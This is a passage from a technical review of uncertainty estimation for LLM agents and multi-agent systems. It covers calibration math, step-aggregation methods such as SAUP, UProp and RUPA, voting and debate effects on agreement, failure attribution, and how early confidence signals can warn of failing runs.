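Multiplying the probabilities for two steps gives the correct joint probability only when the correlation between the steps, ρ, is zero. With more than two steps, even the correlations between all pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the joint probability.

There is an exact product, but it uses different numbers. Let λₜ be the chance that step t fails *given that every earlier step succeeded*. Then the chance R that all T steps succeed is

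R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

With the shared coin, λ₁ is 1/2 in both cases. If heads makes both steps succeed, λ₂ is 0 and R is 1/2, but if the steps need opposite results, λ₂ is 1 and R is 0. The earlier calculation, 0.98⁵⁰, is also exact without assuming independence if 0.98 is each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

These conditional rates are hard to estimate because only runs without an earlier error count toward them. Out of 1,000 runs with a 2% failure rate at each step, about 370 reach step 50 without an error, and only about seven of those fail there.

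The rule also assumes that a run with one failed step has failed. Agents retry commands and correct mistakes, so this assumption often doesn't hold. One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards, which makes the rule true by definition. But then labeling a step requires knowing how the rest of the run could go, which is what the monitor was supposed to predict.

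Two biases affect a product of confidence scores, usually in opposite directions. The product is too high if the agent overrates each step, and too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Lin and colleagues measured both biases in chains of four questions that an agent answered in a row. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the chain. The agent's errors were correlated in only one of the four conditions, and so weakly that the correlation may be due to chance. In that condition, overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error, and dependence had an effect about a tenth as large.

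Dependence between steps mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to find and move objects. A built-in planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal, so the researchers could count a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For one model, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, but 27% of runs had no wrong step.

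### Other ways to combine steps

A monitor can also summarize the step scores without multiplying them. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last, average and lowest confidence in a run. If an agent's confidence over three steps is 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95, the last is 0.95, the average is 0.75 and the lowest is 0.40. The lowest value suits tasks in which one bad step ruins the run. The last value makes more sense if the agent can recover from a bad step, provided that its confidence reflects whether it has.

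**SAUP** gives some steps more weight than others. Zhao and colleagues compute

U = √( (1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

where Uᵢ is the uncertainty at step i, Wᵢ its weight and N the number of steps. Squaring makes high values count for more. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.30, while this formula gives 0.46. The weight is high when the agent has drifted away from the original question, or when what it finds doesn't fit what it was trying to do. A text-comparison model measures both distances. In the full version, the distances feed a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model of states that nobody can observe directly. It estimates whether the run is on course, somewhat off course or far off course, and learns to do so from steps that people have labeled by hand.

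Averaged over three models and three question-answering tasks, the uncertainty of a single step had an AUROC of 0.63. Combining all steps with equal weights raised this to 0.67, and using the plain distances as weights raised it to 0.73. The hidden Markov model, which relies on hand labeling that Zhao and colleagues themselves call slow and costly, added only about another 0.01.

**UProp** tries to measure the uncertainty that a step inherits. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to open either of two log files, and that each file leads to a different but obvious next step. Once the agent has opened a file, its next decision has an entropy of zero. Seen from the start of the task, though, that decision was a coin toss with an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it inherited from the choice of file. Duan and colleagues split the total accordingly:

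total uncertainty at step t = entropy given the earlier decisions + information shared with the earlier decisions

The shared term is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one decision reduces the entropy of another. Computing it exactly would require exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step, picks one at random to continue with, and repeats the whole run ten times. A 20-step task then requires about 2,000 sampled decisions, compared with 20 for the agent alone.

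UProp's estimate is cruder than its theory because, after the approximations, the current decision cancels out of the formula, and the inherited part depends only on how much the alternatives at earlier steps resembled the ones chosen. This assumes that similar decisions have similar consequences, which is doubtful for commands, where changing one character can change the result. On Linux operating system tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the plain average of step entropies from the same samples. On multi-step reasoning questions, UProp scored 0.628 and the plain average 0.593. For most uses, a gain of two to four points would not justify a hundredfold increase in sampling.

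**Trajectory calibration** uses a statistical model to learn which patterns in a run predict success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) converts a finished run into 48 numbers, some of which describe how confidence changes from step to step, including reversals and sudden shifts. A simple model uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the run succeeded. With so few features, the model can be fitted to a limited set of labeled runs, and an operator can see which features lowered the estimate. Because the features describe the whole run, the estimate is better suited to deciding whether to accept a result than to deciding when to interrupt the work.

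### Repetition and conflict between steps

An agent that runs the same failing command for the fifth time may be confident, with low entropy, so averaging its entropy over the run won't reveal the problem. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the riskiest step in failed runs nearly always repeated earlier behavior (an average score of 0.98), usually made no progress (0.88 for stagnation), and often conflicted with feedback from the environment. These scores come only from failed runs, so they don't show how much successful agents repeat themselves.

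Their method, RUPA, treats the run as a network of events. It links the current step to the latest observation, to earlier steps that it repeats or extends, and to feedback that reports a failure. Each link has a weight wᵢ, which is larger for kinds of relation that vary more between runs and for stronger matches, and which shrinks with distance in time. The risk that the current step inherits through the network is the weighted average

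G = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where Pᵢ is the risk already attached to the earlier event, and Qᵢ is a penalty for drifting away from the original goal, which applies only to the link with that goal. The final score adds a fading memory of all earlier risk and the entropy of the current step. When the agent confidently repeats a command that has failed, the link to the first attempt carries the risk forward.

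Ma and colleagues tested six open models on customer service, terminal commands and general research tasks. With Gemma4-26B, average AUROC was 0.711 for entropy, 0.721 for UProp, 0.761 for SAUP and 0.780 for RUPA. With Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.559, 0.588, 0.595 and 0.656. RUPA scored highest, but it led the best alternative by only about two to five points in the four models with the clearest published averages, and it reached only 0.594 on terminal tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. Some of its lead may also be unrelated to the model's uncertainty, because RUPA assigns risk to failed commands, empty results and contradictory feedback, which a monitor could count without any probabilities.

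In a preliminary test on airline customer-service tasks in the same paper, the probability of the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.205. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though the paper describes it as close to guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.795, so runs in which the agent wrote more predictable text tended to fail more often on those tasks. Before using any signal to trigger an intervention, an operator should check whether high or low values predict failure.

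### Testing confidence against the step number

The detective-game monitor always had the turn number as an input, so it was unclear how much the uncertainty statistics added. To test this for stated confidence, Lin and colleagues asked the agent at each step for the probability that the whole run would succeed, and compared its answers with forecasts from a simple formula based only on the step number. The formula estimated from other runs how often runs that reach a given step go on to succeed.

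They scored calibration with a measure called *TC-ECE*, for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. Every step is a checkpoint with a forecast, and each forecast is compared with how the run eventually ended. The checkpoints go into ten bins by forecast, and

TC-ECE = Σ (share of checkpoints in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average forecast in the bin|

A score of zero is perfect. The first task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, with at most six steps per run. The other tasks used ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per run.

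| Task and model | Stated confidence: TC-ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step number: TC-ECE | Step number: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA with Qwen, the differences were too small to show which signal was better. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Llama's confidence ranked runs worse than chance, so a monitor that relied on it would have interrupted the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, usually finished the same HotpotQA questions in two or three steps. The step number therefore ranked its runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and stated confidence ranked them better. Its probabilities were still poorly calibrated (TC-ECE 0.248), although it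 answered more questions correctly than Qwen.

The step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful runs stop early and failing ones continue until they run out of steps. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so the step number partly reflects task difficulty. Still, a signal that predicts failure no better than the step number is of little use as a trigger for intervention. The comparison did not include SAUP, UProp or trajectory calibration. Their scores can vary with the length of a run, so it would be useful to test them against the step number too.

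The comparison has to use the current step rather than the run's final length, which a live monitor can't know. On HotpotQA with Qwen, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Using the final length in the formula raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but most of that gain came from what the final length reveals about the outcome.

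Pooling all the steps also hid a large error. For example, if an agent forecasts 60% at 100 early checkpoints, of which 80% lead to success, and 60% at 100 late ones, of which 40% do, the pooled success rate is 60%. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated, although the early ones are 20 points too low and the late ones 20 points too high. Similarly, on HotpotQA, Qwen's average forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama and Gemini were overconfident from the start and became more so. In every configuration, the forecasts were most inflated late in the run, when few of the remaining runs would succeed.

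Rescaling the forecasts on pooled data didn't correct this. On HotpotQA, it reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. With Llama in ALFWorld, it produced a forecast of about 11% at every checkpoint, which was the share of all checkpoints that came from successful runs. That share is lower than the 32% of runs that succeeded because failing runs are longer and contribute more checkpoints. The rescaled forecasts had a TC-ECE below 0.001, the best of any method tried on those runs, but their AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance.

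## Uncertainty when agents talk to each other

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's evidence, so an error can spread along with the confidence attached to it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes how each agent in a chain may weaken, keep, alter, amplify or correct a made-up claim it receives. If four agents agree, a monitor needs to determine whether they reached the answer separately or got it from one another.

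Most of the evidence comes from studies in which several models each answer a question, with or without seeing the others' answers. Few of these studies involve tools or long runs.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One agent's "yes" is four times as likely when the answer is yes (80%) as when it is no (20%), so it puts the odds of yes at 4 to 1. If the agents err independently, three yes votes give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a 98.5% chance that the answer is yes. If two of the agents copied the first, the votes look the same, but the chance is still 80%.

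Lin and colleagues give the general rule, in which independent votes add up on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds after the votes = log-odds before + Σⱼ ln [ P(vote j if the answer is right) / P(vote j if it is wrong) ]

Each yes vote in the example adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds, and a no vote would subtract the same amount. A 2–1 split therefore leaves odds of 4 to 1, as does a 5–4 split among nine agents. When agents differ in accuracy, counting votes isn't enough. A vote from an agent that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, so it outweighs the votes of two agents that are right 80% of the time, which together multiply the odds by 16.

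The formula assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Even partial copying violates this assumption and makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.8 when it answers independently, but the second and third each copy the first agent half the time. All three are then right with probability 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 and all wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. On the logarithmic scale, that is equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

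Agents can also make the same mistakes without communicating. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a design based on voting, initially assumes that repeated calls to a model err independently if they use different random seeds, although it also considers relaxing this assumption. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that independence can fail badly when questions differ in difficulty. In three of four tests on graduate-level science questions, a simulation that treated all questions as equally hard predicted a wrong consensus at most 0.6% of the time, and in the fourth it predicted 8.8%. The observed figures were between 42% and 60%. On some questions, most samples give the same wrong answer even with different random seeds.

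### What conversation does to votes

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines *false consensus* as a state in which the share of agents that accept an error stays above a set level for several rounds. Debate makes agents more likely to agree, whether or not their answer is correct. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94–99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered their answers alone. The groups usually settled on the answer that already had a majority, even when it was wrong.

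When agents agree after a debate, their arguments may have little to do with it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of models that judged candidates, first voting blindly and then debating. Only 25% of the first verdicts were unanimous. Most of the later convergence came from giving the judges a second look and showing them the other votes, and the full debate added only 4.3 percentage points. The researchers also replaced one judge's vote with the result of a check that executed the candidate. Before the debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, each time for the better, but after one round of debate it changed none. The eight changes are few and involved only two candidates, but an operator who wants to use disagreement as an alarm should record the votes before the agents see each other's answers.

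Debate can also break up agreement. On one dataset in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of ordinary debate. When the agents had to state their grounds for each claim, the share fell slightly, from 0.6% to 0.4%.

Theory doesn't settle whether debate improves answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two mathematical accounts. In one, debate can beat a majority vote. In the other, agents update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers. They become more alike, but the expected share of correct answers stays the same from round to round.

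### Comparing agents with and without messages

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. They combined four small open models with five prompting styles to make 20 agents, and gave them questions from five benchmarks. The agents answered separately or in one of four communication patterns, and the most common answer became the final one. In a debate, every agent saw all the first answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it. In a hub-and-spoke panel, one agent saw everyone's answers and the others saw none. In a tree, answers passed upwards from pairs of agents.

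The same agents had also answered each question alone, so the researchers could count how many switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They emphasize that in a chain, nearly a third of the agents that had been right on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, became wrong. But the hub-and-spoke figures measure how much switching happens by chance, since only one agent in that arrangement had seen another agent's answer.

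| Benchmark | Right to wrong, hub and spoke | Right to wrong, chain | Wrong to right, hub and spoke | Wrong to right, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% | 54.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.3% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 35.1% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 13.3% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 17.1% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 23.1% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 9.5% |

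On TruthfulQA, the chain accounts for about 9 of the 32 points. On school maths, it corrected many mistakes and did almost no harm. Messages seem to do the most harm when a wrong answer is plausible and popular.

Even when messages between agents raise accuracy, they make the agents' errors less independent. Two agents built on different models and answering alone had a correlation of 0.35 in whether they were right. Arranging agents in a chain added 0.18 to this correlation, and having them debate added 0.12. Sharing an underlying model added 0.10, but the same analysis attributes none of the explained variance to this factor. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of that size. Sharing a prompting style added only 0.01. Giving copies of one model different roles may therefore make a panel look more varied than it is.

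The share of agents behind the winning answer can overstate or understate how likely that answer is to be right. If 8 of 20 agents agree and the other 12 give 12 different answers, the vote share is 40%, but the winning answer may well be right. Vote shares are commonly too low in this way when agents answer separately. The average gap between vote share and accuracy was 18.0 points for separate answers, 14.6 after a debate and 19.5 in a chain, where it varied greatly between benchmarks.

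To correct the vote share, Huang and colleagues built **CAGE-CAL**, which estimates the chance that the panel's winning answer is right. It compares the panel's run with a second run in which the same agents answered the same question without any messages. For each run, it builds a graph of the agents, with links that record which agents saw each other's answers and how often they were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The graph also groups agents that share a model, a prompting style or an answer. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, then makes the estimate from both lists and the difference between them. CAGE-CAL doesn't discount individual votes or change the answer. Lin and colleagues' survey describes a more fine-grained method than the one in the paper, saying that it removes messages, checks which votes change and discounts those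 that do.

CAGE-CAL distinguished correct panel answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the plain vote share. Its calibration error was 5.6 points. Rescaling reduced the vote share's calibration error to 7.0 points without any network, so CAGE-CAL's larger benefit was in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Its AUROC was still 0.82 on a communication pattern left out of training.

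The comparison with the silent run contributed little of this improvement. A network given only the run with messages reached 0.813, and adding the silent run raised it to 0.819, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats. For most purposes, that doesn't justify running every panel twice. Most of the improvement over vote share came from BBH (0.66 to 0.90) and MMLU-Pro (0.62 to 0.78), which both mix many kinds of question. The network has access to results on similar questions and an encoding of the answers, so it may partly have learned which kinds of question are hard.

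Telling a judge model which agents had seen whose answers barely helped. The judge read all the answers and estimated the chance that the winning one was right. Its AUROC was 0.706 without this information and 0.713 with it.

### Comparing whole runs

Vote counts use only the final answers. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the work leading up to those answers varies. Its method, **MATU**, runs the whole multi-agent system on the same task ten times. A text-embedding model converts every message and tool result into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists become the rows of a table for each agent in each run, with one row per step. MATU stacks the tables into a three-dimensional array, or *tensor*, with uneven edges because some runs are longer than others.

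The next step is a *tensor decomposition*, which tries to rebuild the array from a small number R of shared patterns. If the ten runs followed much the same plan, a few patterns reproduce nearly everything. If they went in different directions, much is left over. With X the original array and X̂_R the version rebuilt from R patterns, the uncertainty score adds up what is left over for each number of patterns tried:

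U = Σ_R ‖X − X̂_R‖

The researchers tested MATU on three multi-agent systems: a pair of agents in conversation, a lead agent that assigns work to others, and a system that picks the next agent as it runs. They tested each system with three models and three sets of questions, for a total of 27 comparisons. In all 27, MATU ranked runs better than every alternative, including P(True) and SAUP, the weighted step score from the previous section. But its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 and averaged 0.65, compared with 0.59 for P(True). MATU averaged 0.61 with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

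Ten complete runs per task is a lot of computation for that, and MATU still misses a mistake if all ten runs make it. The formula as printed doesn't divide by the number of steps, so runs may score as uncertain just because they are long. A comparison of MATU with run length alone would be useful.

Huang and colleagues tested an adapted MATU on their panels and got an AUROC of 0.60, well below the 0.73 for counting votes. Their version used the agents' final answers rather than a record of their steps, so the result is weak evidence of how MATU would perform on longer tasks. It does show that a more elaborate measure of disagreement can do worse than a simple count.

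### Sending confidence along with messages

If agents share how confident they are, they could in principle give less weight to each other's uncertain answers. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, all long since superseded. Each model wrote an answer, an explanation and its confidence, then read what the others had written and could revise its own response, for up to three rounds. Where the data allowed, the prompt also included human explanations that had previously led the other models to correct a mistake.

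The team's answer was the one with the highest total weight, where f is a function that rescales each model's stated confidence pᵢ:

team answer = the answer a with the largest Σ f(pᵢ), summed over agents that chose a

If two agents choose A with weights of 0.3 each and one chooses B with a weight of 0.8, B wins.

ReConcile beat earlier methods on seven benchmarks by up to 11.4 points, mostly in tests on 100 questions each. Little of this gain seems to come from the weighting, because the researchers found that an unweighted majority vote also worked well and the rescaled weights were only slightly better. The debate methods they compared it with used several copies of ChatGPT, while ReConcile used three different models, and the researchers identified this variety as critical in their analysis.

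Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, took confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it. Three copies of a small model, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, debated for three rounds and then voted. After each round, the researchers computed each agent's average token entropy and passed it on in one of two ways. The first was to write a confidence from 1 to 10 next to the message. The second was to change the receiving model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If a token in agent j's message has weight w, and mⱼ is one divided by that agent's uncertainty, the new weight is

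w × mⱼ × (total attention to the messages before) / (total attention after multiplying by mⱼ)

The last factor keeps the total attention unchanged. Suppose two messages each receive 0.20 of the attention and have uncertainties of 0.5 and 1.0. Multiplying by 2 and 1 gives 0.40 and 0.20. Scaling these back to a total of 0.40 gives about 0.27 and 0.13, so the more certain message now receives twice as much attention as the other.

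Another test used a perfect signal, which marked each message as right or wrong using the answer key. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No confidence | Entropy as text | Entropy through attention | Perfect signal as text | Perfect signal through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 54% | 55% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 63% | 64% | 67% | 72% |

With real entropy, the gains were within or close to the margin of error. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.63, so it often directed attention to the wrong message. The results with a perfect signal show that a better signal than entropy could have helped a lot, and that these models made poor use of confidence written as text. Changing the attention weights also requires access to the model's internals.

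Later evidence gives little reason to think the signal problem has gone away. In the panels that Huang and colleagues studied, the agents' average token probability had an AUROC of 0.56, much worse than counting votes. Lin and colleagues report in their survey that later ablations, which test a method by removing parts of it, suggest that the calibration of stated confidence and the variety of the panel matter. They also warn that models tend to give in when confidently contradicted, so sharing confidence scores could encourage conformity.

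Even calibrated confidence can mislead when agents pass it on. Suppose that agent A is calibrated and 80% sure of an answer, and that agent B knows only what A wrote, so it correctly reports 80% too. If agent C treats the two reports as independent evidence, it multiplies their odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. C is overconfident because it counted A's evidence twice. Agents need to pass on the source of each confidence score so that others can tell when two reports rest on the same evidence.

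### Which agent to correct

An agent that shows uncertainty may have received the error from another agent. This may be one reason why repeating only the turn of the agent that triggered the alarm didn't help in the detective game. Suppose a planner sends plans to a writer. The planner gets 20% of plans wrong, a wrong plan always leads to a wrong answer, and the writer turns 10% of the good plans into wrong answers. Then 28% of answers are wrong, and the planner's errors cause 20 of those 28 percentage points, or 71% of the wrong answers, although the errors may become visible only in the writer's output.

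A weak uncertainty signal hardly changes this. If the planner shows low uncertainty on 70% of its good plans and 50% of its bad ones, a low reading reduces the probability that the planner is at fault only from 71% to 64%. Lin and colleagues describe a Bayesian network that does this kind of calculation for a system with a planner, an evaluator and an answer generator. The network combines disagreement between samples with self-evaluation scores to estimate the probability that each stage is at fault.

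Research on *failure attribution* tries to find the source of a failure from the run's log. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, and *CoLFA* (2026), an attribution method, cite more than a dozen studies between them, most from 2025 and 2026. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark, measures how often a method identifies the responsible agent and how often it identifies the decisive step. The step is much harder to guess. In a run with four equally active agents and 40 steps, a random guess finds the agent 25% of the time and the step 2.5% of the time. The benchmark also reports step accuracy with a tolerance that counts near misses as correct. A near miss may be good enough for a person reading the log, but a monitor that rolls the run back to one step too late leaves the error in place.

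These scores also come from completed runs known to have failed. A live monitor has to work without the rest of the log, and it may flag an agent as at fault in a run that would have succeeded. Accuracy on failed runs therefore likely overstates how well attribution would work during a run.

There may not be a single correct agent to blame either. In the game where Intel falsely denied that suspect 3 was sad, one could blame Intel for the false answer, or the Accuser for not noticing that Intel's earlier list of happy suspects left out suspect 3. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such disagreements are part of the attribution problem, and scores methods against several human judgements instead of one. Language models did well by that standard when sampled several times. Accepting more than one answer makes the task easier, so this result doesn't contradict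 low accuracy against a single label. When choosing a correction, it is often more useful to ask which change would have saved the run. In this game, either a true answer from Intel or a check by the Accuser might have been enough.

Speaking order can also make an agent seem more to blame than it is. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one agent in a group false information. In the three-agent debates that used the full sample, this agent always spoke last, and most of its apparent influence on the group came from that fixed order.

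Recording where each claim came from could let a monitor distinguish three separate sources from one source repeated three times. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), messages have structured fields that cite the evidence they rely on, so the researchers can see whether an agent used a piece of evidence directly or got it from an earlier message. This record leaves out evidence that agents mention only in the free text, which the researchers didn't search.

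### A shared register of uncertainty

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose keeping such records for a whole system. Their example is software in which several agents interpret ultrasound scans of the heart. Every known uncertainty has an entry in a shared register, which lists its type, the parts of the system it affects, the evidence, a confidence level, the risk and an expiry time. The entry also links to the uncertainties that uncertainty depends on (upstream) and contributes to (downstream).

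An entry begins as *detected* and becomes *characterized* once the system has determined its type and severity. It is marked *mitigated* while the system gathers evidence or runs checks. It may end as *resolved*, or as *expired* if someone makes the decision despite the remaining doubt. If the risk stays high, it is *escalated* to a more senior agent or a person. Separate components detect problems, analyse the evidence, create and update entries, choose a response and carry it out.

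In one of the paper's examples, a newborn's scan lacks blood-flow measurements, and the system suggests a heart defect with a confidence of 0.72. With the upstream link, the system could trace the uncertainty to the missing measurements and request them, instead of asking the diagnosing agent to think again. In another example, a general triage agent treats a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent correctly classifies it as normal for a newborn. Averaging their confidence would be useless, because the agents interpret the heart rate differently.

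None of this has experimental support yet. The paper reports no experiments, although its abstract refers to improved reliability. It leaves implementing the framework in other safety-critical fields to future work. Lin and colleagues' survey credits the paper with findings from failure post-mortems, but the paper contains none.

The design also requires agents to report calibrated confidence and link their conclusions to evidence, which they don't reliably do. An agent that is confidently wrong may never trigger an entry, and a missing upstream link would make a copied claim look independent. A first test could be to plant known errors in one agent's inputs and measure whether operators find the source more often with the register than with an ordinary log.

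## How early uncertainty gives warning

A live monitor has to warn while someone can still save the run, or at least before the agent has used most of its budget. Most tests of uncertainty signals score finished runs, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether the signal became useful at step 5 or step 50. The results in this section come from single agents unless stated otherwise.

### Confidence before and after the answer

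In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li and colleagues tracked the uncertainty of five open models through long web-research tasks. The models ranged in size from Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) to Kimi K2.6 (a trillion). The questions came from BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted 646 questions eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs. The agent could search Google or read a web page, up to 80 times per run.

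At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed entropy and three other measures from its token probabilities. They took readings at 11 evenly spaced points in every run of at least 11 steps. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals never beat stated confidence alone.

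The wording of the prompt could have caused some of this. The researchers asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, and a search can be useful even in a run that ends with a wrong answer. They therefore tried two other prompts on one model, asking for the chance that the final answer would be correct. Confidence again became informative only near the end of the run, so the wording is probably not the main cause.

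### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On one BrowseComp question, the agent took seven steps to identify someone who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
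| 1 | Searches for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Rewords the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches again, combining the two clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Looks for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

The first two readings come from a search that the agent soon dropped, so they give little information about the final answer. Confidence was lowest at step 4, the search that produced the lead. A monitor that triggered when confidence fell below 60% would have interrupted the agent just as it found the right approach.

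The researchers counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found a switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The share was 69.7% on BrowseComp-zh and 36.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The true rates are probably higher, because this search found only 76% of the switches that people identified in 200 runs.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. The rise appeared on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty doesn't explain it, but closeness to the end of the run might. The steps after the last switch are also the latest in the run, when the agent may already have an answer and be checking it. Comparing runs with and without a switch, at the same distance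 from the end, would separate the two explanations. The study doesn't include that comparison, so path switching is a plausible cause but not an established one. The last switch would also be hard to use in a live monitor, because nobody knows during the run whether a switch is the last.

### What a halfway alarm would do

Halfway through their runs, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate. The prompt may explain part of the halfway gap, since confidence that a search will be useful isn't the same as confidence that the run will succeed.

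Rescaling could remove the gap without making early alarms any better at identifying failing runs. Li and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of alarms that fall on failing runs, and *recall*, the share of failing runs that get an alarm. The last column below is calculated from these figures and the average failure rate of 62%. It is approximate because the published figures are averages over 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

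| When the monitor reads confidence | Fires below | Precision | Recall | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% | about 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% | about 88% |
| At the end | 80% | 95% | 46% | about 4% |
| At the end | 90% | 88% | 76% | about 17% |

With the 90% threshold, a monitor that acts halfway through each run would interrupt nearly all of them. Its alarms would be right 64% of the time, hardly better than picking runs at random.

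In the formula from the detective game, gain = s(1 − s)(f − g), s is the success rate, and f and g are the shares of failing and successful runs that the monitor restarts. With the better threshold in each case, f − g is about 0.14 halfway through a run and 0.59 at the end. If 38% of runs succeed, restarting flagged runs once raises the success rate by about 3 percentage points halfway and 14 at the end. Real gains would be smaller, because a second attempt at a hard question often fails too. Restarting halfway saves the second half of the abandoned run, but if all runs were equally long, waiting until the end would still gain about twice as much per extra step.

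### Tasks where actions leave a mark

Early confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence at different points in the run.

| Model | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

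Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from whether an agent's actions make lasting changes. An agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but a command can overwrite a file, and every later step has to deal with the result. Early trouble is therefore more likely to affect the outcome. The agents also changed direction less often, in 50% of runs compared with 86.8% on BrowseComp.

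This explanation fits the results for all three models, but command-line tasks differ from web research in many other ways. A direct test would give agents the same tasks with and without the ability to undo their actions, but nobody has run one yet. Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Qwen3.5-122B had an AUROC of 0.76 after 20% of the run and only 0.78 after 70%. We would expect so little change if the model's confidence mostly reflected how hard the task looked at the start.

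### Hard tasks and failing runs

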